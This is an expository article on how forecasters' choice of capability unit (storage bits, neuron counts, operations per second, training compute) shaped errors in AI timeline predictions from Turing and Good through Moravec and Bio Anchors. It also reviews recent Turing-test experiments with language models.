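# How the choice of capability unit shaped errors in long-range AI forecasts

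## From a unit of measurement to a forecast date

A long-range AI forecast estimates, years or decades ahead, when computers will reach some level of ability, most often the human level. Nobody can measure general ability directly, so forecasters usually pick a quantity they can measure, the capability unit, decide how much of it human-level AI needs, and extrapolate to the date when that much will exist. In 1950 the unit was bits of storage. Later forecasters counted neurons, synapses, operations per second, parameters and the arithmetic used to train a model, and since 2025 many have used the length of the tasks an AI system can finish.

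A forecast of this kind has four parts. The present level is how much of the unit today's systems have, and the growth rate is how fast that amount rises. The threshold is the amount the forecaster thinks a given capability needs, and it often comes from an anchor, a reference point such as the human brain. The conversion is the assumed relation between an amount of the unit and actual capability, which lets the forecaster infer "a computer this able will exist" from "a computer this fast will exist". The first three parts are numbers that yield a date by arithmetic, even if the conversion is false.

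### The units

A neuron is a nerve cell that signals to other cells with electrical impulses, or spikes. The human brain has roughly 10¹¹ (a hundred billion) neurons, according to *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. The number of neurons does not measure how much computation each one performs.

Synapses are the connections through which a spike in one neuron affects the next, and Carlsmith estimates that the human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them. Learning consists partly of changes at synapses, so it is natural to compare them with a computer's memory as well as its speed.

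Operations per second measure how fast a computer works. Older forecasts use MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Newer ones use FLOP/s, where one FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation on numbers in a format like scientific notation. Forecasters have to estimate how many operations per second the brain performs. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought that neurons fire only 0.1 to 1 times a second, allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal that arrives at a synapse, and got a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Both started from the same number of neurons, but the firing rates they used differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

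A computer also needs more than speed. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synapses in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

Parameters are the numbers in an artificial neural network that training adjusts. They correspond loosely to synapses. A parameter count measures a model's size, not how long the model trained or on what data.

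Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Training compute became the standard unit after Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, compared it with biological quantities.

### The arithmetic of a date

Suppose the unit now stands at P and multiplies by a factor g every year. After t years it stands at P × gᵗ. The forecast date is the moment when this equals the threshold T, so gᵗ = T/P, and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

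years to threshold = log(threshold / present level) / log(yearly growth factor)

Any logarithm base works. In base ten, the numerator is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) remaining.

A gap of six orders of magnitude takes about 30 years to close if the measured quantity doubles every 18 months. At that rate it grows by a factor of about 1.59 a year, or 0.2007 orders of magnitude, and 6 / 0.2007 is about 30. If the quantity instead grows fourfold a year, or 0.602 orders of magnitude, the gap closes in about 10 years.

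If the threshold is wrong by a factor of ten, the gap changes by one order of magnitude, which moves the forecast date by 5 years at the slower rate and 1.7 years at the faster one. The shift is the same whether the threshold is two orders of magnitude away or twenty. A tenfold error in the present level moves the date equally far, because the formula uses only the ratio of the threshold to the present level.

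An error in the growth rate, by contrast, makes the forecast wait too long or too short by a fixed proportion. Someone who assumes a doubling every 12 months when the true figure is 18 will forecast a wait two-thirds as long as the true one. The forecast will be off by one year if the true wait is 3 years, and by ten if it is 30.

Bostrom's paper shows both effects in a real forecast. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom considered two thresholds for matching the brain, 10¹⁴, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had scaled up from the retina, and his own 10¹⁷, which he treated as an upper bound. The lower threshold was 6 doublings away and the higher one 16. With a doubling time of 12 months, the formula gives the start of 2004 for the lower threshold and the end of 2013 for the higher one. With 18 months, it gives the start of 2007 and the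 end of 2021. (Bostrom's own dates, 2004 to 2008 and "about 2015 or 2024", are up to two years later.) The choice of doubling time therefore moves the near date by 3 years and the far date by 8, while the thousandfold difference between the brain estimates moves the forecast by 10 to 15 years.

These dates are hardware forecasts, and they did well. Carlsmith put Japan's Fugaku supercomputer at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, above even the higher threshold, but Fugaku had no program that could do everything a person can.

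Forecasters have disagreed a good deal about growth rates, even though these rest on data. Bostrom complained that it was unclear what Moore's law, the rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, stated. Its doubling time had drifted between one year and two, and Gordon Moore originally wrote about how many components fit on a chip, which is not the same as speed. Bostrom also doubted that the law had much predictive power beyond about 2012, yet both of his dates for the higher threshold fall after that.

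Training compute has had the same trouble. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports Amodei and Hernandez's finding that it doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. A later reanalysis, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), offers two explanations for its slower estimate. Either a single trend slowed from a 4-month to a 5-month doubling after 2017, or a separate class of very large, very well-funded models split off in late 2015 and the earlier analysis mixed the two groups. The reanalysis favours the split, partly because the single trend failed to continue past 2017. The research group Epoch AI's dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), now shows a doubling every 5.2 months since 2020.

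A forecaster also has to decide which trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI has AI chips improving by 49% a year in performance per dollar since 2023, while frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. Here is what each rate does to the same gap:

| Assumed growth | Yearly factor | Wait for six orders of magnitude | Shift from a tenfold threshold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49 | 35 years | 5.8 years |
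| Doubling every 18 months | 1.59 | 30 years | 5.0 years |
| Doubling every 12 months | 2 | 20 years | 3.3 years |
| Fourfold a year | 4 | 10 years | 1.7 years |
| Frontier training compute since 2020 | 5 | 8.6 years | 1.4 years |
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 11.5 | 5.6 years | 0.9 years |

Higher spending accounts for most of the difference between the 35-year row and the 8.6-year row. Training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year over the longer period since 2010, and Epoch AI likewise attributes most of that growth to higher spending. Training costs are now rising 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate a training run would cost about 276,000 times as much in ten years. The formula assumes a constant rate, so anyone who uses the fast rows to forecast a distant date is also forecasting that budgets will keep growing.

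### Running a mind and producing one

The compute needed to run a mind is a rate, measured in FLOP/s, whereas the compute needed to produce one is the total FLOP used in training. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times more, to train.

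The simplest way to estimate the compute needed to train a brain-sized system is to multiply the compute needed to run it by the length of a human upbringing. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* describes Cotra's version, in which 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, over 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds) makes 10²⁴ FLOP. A computer only just fast enough to run such a mind would therefore need 30 years to train one. A developer who wants the result in three months needs a machine 120 times faster, which arrives about ten years later if computer speed doubles every 18 months. This estimate assumes that the machine learns from experience as efficiently as a child does, but AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played 4.9 million games against itself in training, far more than a person could play in a lifetime.

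Early forecasters recognized the distinction between training a system and running it. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, to do the training and then copy the results into many robots. But he based his date for humanlike robots, the 2020s, on the cost of running them.

### Where the date goes wrong

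Errors in the threshold are the easiest to see because forecasters keep revising the number. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec reports that his estimate for the brain rose from 10¹² to 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second as he changed his method. The two ends of Carlsmith's range, 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, give forecast dates 20 years apart if computing power doubles every 18 months, and 6 to 7 years apart if it grows fourfold a year.

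Brain-based thresholds also bias forecast dates, in either direction. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only existing bridge. If that bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better design might use far fewer. A threshold that is sufficient but higher than necessary makes the forecast date too late. Leaving out training, memory or software pushes the date earlier.

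A wrong growth rate has the effects already described, and it does most damage to the longest forecasts.

The third source of error is a conversion that changes as methods improve. When researchers find better training methods, each FLOP buys more capability, and a threshold that was right for the old methods becomes too high. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's report, describes her treating this improvement as steady and predictable, so that she could add it to the growth in compute. The formula needs only a small change. If better methods divide the required amount by a factor a each year, the wait becomes:

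years to threshold = log(threshold / present level) / (log g + log a)

If better methods halved the requirement every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the 10-year wait at fourfold annual growth would drop to 6.6 years, and the 30-year wait at an 18-month doubling would drop to 12. Ignoring better methods therefore always makes the forecast date too late, and the error is larger when the forecast assumes slow hardware growth. The date can also be too early if the hardware arrives before anyone knows how to write or train the software, as happened with Fugaku in 2020.

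Errors can also cancel. Suppose the true gap is six orders of magnitude and the true doubling time is 18 months. A forecaster who sets the threshold a hundred times too low and assumes a doubling time of 27 months will still get the correct answer, about 30 years. A correct date is therefore only weak evidence that the unit was good.

### Judging a forecast

A forecast is too early, or overshoots, when its date comes before the capability does. It is too late, or undershoots, when the capability comes, or is on course to come, before the date. Judging either error requires knowing when the capability arrived, and people don't agree on that for human-level AI.

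In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI (artificial general intelligence, a common name for roughly human-level AI) had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally agreed. Neither specified a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted empirical test exists. In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues had already called the evidence for human-level AI clear in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig had announced AGI's arrival in a 2023 essay, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Musser also quotes Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the whole internet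 to learn.

A forecast of human-level AI for 2024 was thus about right if Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are correct, and too early if Bach is. A forecast for 2040 is too late on the first view but could still prove right on the second. The dates AI researchers give in surveys also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites one survey whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Verdicts on forecasts of human-level AI dated near the present or later are therefore provisional.

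## Storage bits and artificial neurons, 1950 to 1970

The mathematician Alan Turing made the first famous forecast based on a capability unit, using bits as the unit. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), he called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one human and one machine, and has to say which is which. The machine tries to pass for human, while the human tries to help the interrogator. Turing called this the imitation game, and most people now call it the Turing test.

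### Turing's arithmetic

Turing predicted that by around 2000, a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

Turing based his storage threshold on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He leaned towards the low end, and he believed that people use only a very small fraction of their storage for the higher types of thinking and most of it for keeping visual impressions. He therefore said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹ bits, at least against a blind opponent. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits. Engineers in 1950 could already build stores of 10⁷ bits.

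Turing's forecast required storage to grow a hundredfold in fifty years, which meant doubling only every seven and a half years. Hardware clearly didn't determine the date, and Turing considered the problem "mainly one of programming". He expected engineers to supply the storage, and he thought the machines probably needed no extra speed, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

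Turing also estimated the programming work. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. Sixty people times 1,000 digits times 365 days times 50 years is about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, roughly the same as his storage threshold. He had assumed that people would write every bit of the store by hand, so his storage figure also served as his measure of the work.

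Turing connected bits of storage to ability elsewhere in the paper, when he replied to critics who thought a machine would always behave in too few different ways. He wrote that this complaint was "just a way of saying that it cannot have much storage capacity".

### The due date

Computers reached the forecast storage of 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, on time. Hard disks of that size were common in desktop computers by the early 1990s, and main memory reached it around 2000. Microsoft recommended 128 megabytes of memory for Windows XP, released in 2001.

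The predicted program did not appear. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, offered a silver medal and $25,000 to any program that fooled half the judges in a three-player game. Nobody won it, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025). The organisers of a 2014 event used Turing's easier target of 30% when they announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Temtsin and colleagues object that Turing meant the 70% figure as a prediction, not a pass mark. That is a fair point about the test, but checking the prediction still requires using its figure. A better reason to doubt the 2014 result is that the chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges forgive its poor conversation.

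### Language models play the game

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported the first three-party experiment in which interrogators failed to pick out the machine. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid online volunteers. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which witness was human. In some games, the experimenters told the language models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

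With the persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73% of its games, so interrogators picked it far more often than they picked the real person. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B passed in 56%. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a 15-minute experiment with 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the experiment used GPT-5, which passed in 59% of its games.

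Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. They set no time limit, and their interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, in 36 of 37 games. On their reading of Turing's test, a machine passes if interrogators do no better against it than against a man pretending to be a woman, so they also ran that game, which Turing used to introduce the test. Interrogators in that game were right 16 times out of 37, or 43%.

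Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes, but their own data give little support for this, since game length had no significant effect on accuracy. The prompt may matter more. They instructed the model to answer in formal language, in at most two sentences. In the San Diego and online tests, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36% when it was not given a persona.

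The newest test also had no time limit, and the machine passed. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports 36 games in Finnish, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes, for which the model was asked to write its own role prompt. The experimenters had predicted that judges would beat chance, because models see much less Finnish than English in training, but 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human 23 times and were correct twice. The experimenters told the model how long the human's answer was, which may have helped it.

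| Experiment | System | Time limit | Games in which judges took the machine for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| | LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| | LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| | GPT-4.5, no persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| | ELIZA (1960s chatbot) | 5 minutes | 23% |
| | GPT-4o, no persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
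| | GPT-5, persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| | LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| | ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish | none | 44% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | none | 3% |

Turing's forecast specified five minutes, so the five-minute games are the right test of it. By that test he was about 25 years too early, since he allowed 50 years and it took 75. If Eugene Goostman counts as a pass, the error is 14 years. Even without Goostman, the error may be a year or two smaller than 25, because chatbots were already doing well in an easier, two-party version, where the judge talks to one player and has no human to compare it with. In *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game with two-minute chats, players recognised the chatbots only 60% of the time.

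Turing was less sure of the date than "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" suggests. On BBC radio in 1952, he said a machine would need "at least 100 years" to pass the test. If he meant the same standard as in the paper, that forecast was at least 27 years too late.

### The storage of a passing model

LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. That is 6,500 times Turing's threshold. On a logarithmic scale, it is close to the middle of the range he started from for the brain's storage capacity, so his threshold was low because he discounted that range.

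Passing the Turing test may take fewer than 10¹² bits. LLaMa is the only model with a published size that passed in these experiments. Jones and Bergen chose it because it and GPT-4.5 had done best among seven models in a trial run. Storing each parameter in 4 bits, a common way to shrink a model, would reduce the total to 1.6 × 10¹² bits, but nobody has reported whether the shrunken model still passes.

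The same experiments show that storage and success are only loosely connected. Changing only LLaMa's instructions raised its win rate from 38% to 56%, while its parameters took up the same space. ELIZA, a set of hand-written rules that needs a minute fraction of a language model's storage, did about as well as GPT-4o without a persona. Against the online participants, ELIZA won 27% of its games, three points short of the 30% Turing forecast. Some interrogators judged it human because they thought an AI would never be so rude. Turing's threshold was low, and a program could get near it with far less than 10⁹ bits.

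A better storage threshold would not have made Turing's date accurate either. LLaMa's parameters fill about 810 gigabytes, and one-terabyte hard disks went on sale in 2007, seventeen years before Meta released the model. Running it at conversational speed takes much faster hardware than a 2007 desktop, but Turing thought computers were already fast enough.

### Good's artificial neurons

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, counted neurons instead. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. He estimated that the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, has 5 billion neurons and that the whole brain has 10 billion. His whole-brain estimate is about a tenth of the modern figure.

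In his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, most likely with a very large artificial neural network.

Good wrote that each cortical neuron has 20 to 80 dendrites, the branches that receive signals, and thousands of synapses. Five billion neurons would then have at least five trillion connections. Good suggested making the connections by radio. Each artificial neuron would have a tiny transmitter and receiver, and the accuracy of the tuning would serve as the strength of the link. For a full-scale experiment, he proposed a network of 5 billion units, 10,000 by 10,000 across and 50 thick, which is roughly the proportions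 of the cortex.

At ten dollars a neuron, simulating a whole brain would cost a hundred billion dollars. Good doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", a thousandth of one economist's estimate of John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world. A millikeynes was £100 million, or $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, which would buy 28 million neurons, less than 0.3% of a brain.

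Good wanted all these neurons mainly for recall. He argued that a person can't learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a computer of the 1960s could already store that many. The hard part was finding the relevant one. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has 450 million pairs, and a conventional machine would have to search long lists of associations one by one, while a brain searches in parallel. Good had therefore given up storage as the measure of a mind, fifteen years after Turing used it.

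The neurons were also supposed to reduce the need for programming. If the designers chose the network's settings correctly, it would learn what words meant through reward and punishment, much as a child does. Good thought it fairly probable that once a machine matched an ordinary person, doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent.

His own figures fit badly with such a generous conversion. He noted in 1959 that chimpanzees have almost as many cortical neurons as people, and in 1965 he cited an estimate that whales have three times as many as people and wondered whether some whales were ultraintelligent. He also guessed that a well-designed machine of 10⁹ components might do as well as a carelessly designed one of 10¹³. Those two figures differ by a factor of 10,000, the same as the ends of Carlsmith's range. Growth by that factor takes about 20 years at an 18-month doubling, and the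 number of components can't be used to predict which design anyone will find.

Hardware also reached the lower figure on time. The 128 megabytes of memory in a 2001 desktop computer contained more than 10⁹ transistors, although a memory cell does much less than an artificial neuron. No ultraintelligent machine existed in 2000, and no machine surpasses people at everything in 2026, so the 1965 forecast was at least 26 years too early. If the chatbots of the 2020s are the first really useful artificial brains, the 1959 forecast was more than 30 years too early.

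### Getting the contents in

Storage limits what a program can hold, and a neuron count limits how large a network can be. Neither says how the right contents get there. Both men saw the difficulty, and both expected learning to solve it cheaply. (John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, thought that existing machines were already sufficient.)

Turing wanted a faster method than his sixty programmers and proposed a program that simulates a child's mind, which he compared to a notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He expected that teaching the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child. In a small experiment he taught a machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to consider it a success.

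Turing also noticed that a teacher who uses only rewards and punishments can convey at most about one bit of information with each. Filling a store of 10⁹ bits this way, at one bit a second, day and night, would take 32 years. He proposed also giving the machine orders in a symbolic language, but somebody still had to work out what to tell it.

Good's learning rule was more detailed. An artificial synapse would have a small chance of growing stronger whenever it helped to activate or inhibit a neuron, and a small chance of weakening if it went unused for a while. The rule strengthens active connections whether or not the machine's answer was right, and when the answer is wrong, it can't identify which of several trillion connections to change. Modern training, including LLaMa's, uses the error in the output to calculate an adjustment for every parameter. Writing LLaMa's parameter values by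 hand at Turing's rate of a thousand digits a day would have kept about 355,000 people busy for fifty years.

The learning machines of the time were very far from this. The best known was the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In the 1959 lecture where he predicted artificial brains in about twenty years, Good reported that a perceptron could apparently tell shapes in the left half of its visual field from shapes in the right half. He had heard only a rumour that it could distinguish squares from circles.

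## Operations per second as the measure of a brain, 1974 to 2005

Turing thought the computers of 1950 were already fast enough, and for decades most AI researchers agreed with him. Hans Moravec stopped agreeing in the early 1970s, while trying to get a computer to judge depth from pairs of pictures. The PDP-10 mainframe he used did about a million operations a second, far too few to do this in real time. Moravec concluded that matching a whole nervous system would take even more computing power, and he spent the next thirty years estimating how much.

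### From a retina to a brain

Moravec's best-known estimate starts with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understand its job unusually well, and robot-vision programs do something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, and Moravec reckoned that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. That gives:

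1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

He took the whole brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations a second

This method compares what a piece of tissue achieves with what a program achieves, so it doesn't require knowing how neurons work. When a commentator objected that tiny structures inside each neuron might also compute, Moravec could answer that the retina's output already reflects whatever they contribute. But he had to assume that equally efficient programs are possible for the rest of the brain. His total allows only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which he admitted is probably too few to simulate one, so he was counting on programs that imitate a thousand neurons at a time.

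The scaling from retina to brain is shakier, and Moravec called it a "risky extrapolation" in a later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but, by his measurements, 100,000 times the volume. Scaling by neurons gives 10¹² operations a second, a hundredth of the figure from scaling by volume.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), Anders Sandberg, who studies computational neuroscience, argued that Moravec should have scaled by neuron number instead of volume, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small. He seems to have reversed the direction of the error, because neuron number gives a smaller ratio, which would make Moravec's figure too large. Moravec replied that evolution should maximise computation per unit of volume, since one big neuron with ten thousand synapses might do as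 much computation as 50 small ones, and the tissue takes about the same resources to maintain either way.

Moravec also used too small a volume for the retina. He gave it an area of less than one square centimetre, while anatomists put it at about 11. With the larger area and his thickness of half a millimetre, the brain is about 2,700 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls to about 3 × 10¹². If computing power doubles every 18 months, this correction makes the forecast date nearly eight years earlier.

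### A rising estimate and a receding date

Moravec's first estimate, written up in 1974, compared switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits, rather than using the retina. He got about 10¹² operations a second, a million times the computing power AI researchers had. He thought an Apollo-scale effort could wire together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected such a project, and he allowed about 20 years for a supercomputer to match the brain, given the kind of effort that weapons laboratories made.

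The table sets his later estimates beside these two. The last column gives the year when hardware of roughly that speed and price appeared.

| Estimate made | Method | Operations per second | Machine | Moravec's date | Hardware arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations | 10¹² | A million linked chips, a few billion dollars | About 1984 | 1996, at far lower cost |
| Late 1970s | Switching operations | 10¹² | Weapons-laboratory supercomputer | About 2000 | 1996 |
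| 1988 | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | 2004 |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10¹³ | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 | 2017, with a graphics card |
| 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s | 2025, with a graphics card |

The 1988 figure doesn't quite fit its description. Its estimate of 10¹³ operations per second for the brain is 10,000 times the 10⁹ for the retina, but the neuron counts in Moravec's 1998 paper give a ratio of 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, 10,000 is halfway between the neuron ratio and the volume ratio.

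Moravec's expected date slipped by about 40 years between 1974 and 1998, mostly because he changed his view of who would pay for the computer. The assumed budget fell from about $3 billion to $1,000, a factor of three million, which adds 32 years if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. His estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain rose a hundredfold, which adds another 10 years.

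### Did *Mind Children* predict 2010 or 2028?

Moravec's 1988 forecast is the best known of these and also the most disputed. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec say that his 1988 book projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". Moravec's defenders reply that the book predicted it for 2028.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) used 2010 as a date for hardware. If computing kept improving at the same rate, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach the ten trillion operations a second needed for human equivalence before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. The heading of that part of the book puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. The book's opening sentence, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews in 1988, gives a longer range, to 2038: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years."

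Moravec thought progress in AI depended on the machines ordinary researchers could afford, not on the fastest computer on Earth, so 2010 was not his date for AI. The case for 2028 also has a weakness, because "human equivalence" in that passage may refer only to computing power. His later dates for the robots are near 2040, and Elon University's archive of predictions lists that year from a 1995 interview with *Wired*. The fair reading of the book is a forecast of 2028 to 2038, which cannot be judged wrong yet.

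Ten years before the book, Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) described a system that might achieve human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". That forecast was more than 30 years too early, whether human-level AI has already arrived or is still to come.

### McCarthy's test

The argument about whether speed was the right unit began with *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976). Moravec claimed that AI researchers were like people trying to design a perfect aeroplane without an engine. With enough power, he wrote, anything will fly. He estimated that the human visual system performs ten billion simple operations on points of an image every second, and that a PDP-10 was about a million times too slow to match it.

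John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, replied within weeks in McCarthy (1976), *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He thought a 1976 computer with a good enough program could probably reach that level. He also rejected as "simply false" Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known.

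McCarthy also proposed a test. A computer that is a million times too slow can still do the job; it just takes a million times as long. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 should fully process a picture of a million points in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and a newer model should take 9 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if speed was all that was missing, he should have been able to show one picture that the machine had understood.

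This is a very good objection, and Moravec had no such picture. But neither man separated the work of running a vision program from the work of finding one. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture. If we generously assume a million operations a second and ignore its tiny memory, a PDP-10 could have classified a picture in under three hours, but training the network would have taken it about 317,000 years. With the millionfold increase Moravec wanted, training would have taken four months.

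McCarthy was right that a 1976 computer could have run a program that recognises objects, but researchers needed enormously more computing power to develop one. Moravec correctly said they needed more power, though he argued mostly from the power needed to run the program. McCarthy partly conceded this at the time, writing that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

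### Whose computer sets the pace

Moravec (1998) also made a historical argument in *Power and Presence*. He pointed out that AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computing became far cheaper in that period, but researchers moved from $10 million machines to $10,000 workstations, and the smaller budgets offset the gain. In the 1990s the power available to them rose to over 100 MIPS, and machines started to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

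The economist Robin Hanson asked which computers Moravec's theory referred to. If the pace of AI progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, Hanson argued, then a government could speed up AI by firing nearly all the researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the best machine in the field, Moravec needed evidence about the best machines between 1960 and 1990, but he had described ordinary ones.

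Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer. He said that giving the equipment of 99% of AI laboratories to the other 1% would raise their computing power a hundredfold, a gain he valued at about seven years, but that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that the surviving laboratories would still have ten times the computing power they had before.

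Moravec replied with a simple model. It assumed that human-level AI takes 100 million MIPS, that a workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and that the cost of computing halves every year. With a thousand researchers at ordinary workstations, the hardware would be ready in year 20. Firing all but ten of them and spending the savings on supercomputers would make it ready in year 14. Moravec still preferred the thousand, because he saw research as trial and error that depends heavily on luck, and thought ten people could make too few attempts. Hanson replied that the model needed a function relating researchers and computers to discoveries. If adding researchers never made each one less productive, he argued, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

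Hanson also questioned whether faster chips would help in fields limited by knowledge. Progress in chess, vision, speech and handwriting had tracked the speed of computers, but many researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by speed, and had picked problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. Moravec said that unconscious intuition needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Pressed on how anyone would get the terabytes, he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly had a huge amount of computing power. He was right about the terabytes, since language models train on trillions of words, most of them from a web that was still small in 1998. But the growth of the web is a separate trend that operations per second don't measure, which supports Hanson's objection.

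Another reader, David Villa, asked why someone shouldn't spend $20 million or more on a supercomputer for AI. Moravec thought it would take hundreds of millions, and that too few people saw a need for it. He was happy to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". A handful of companies later spent hundreds of millions on computers for a small number of researchers, and the plan Moravec had rejected in his own model became the way the leading laboratories work.

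### Kurzweil, Bostrom and Legg

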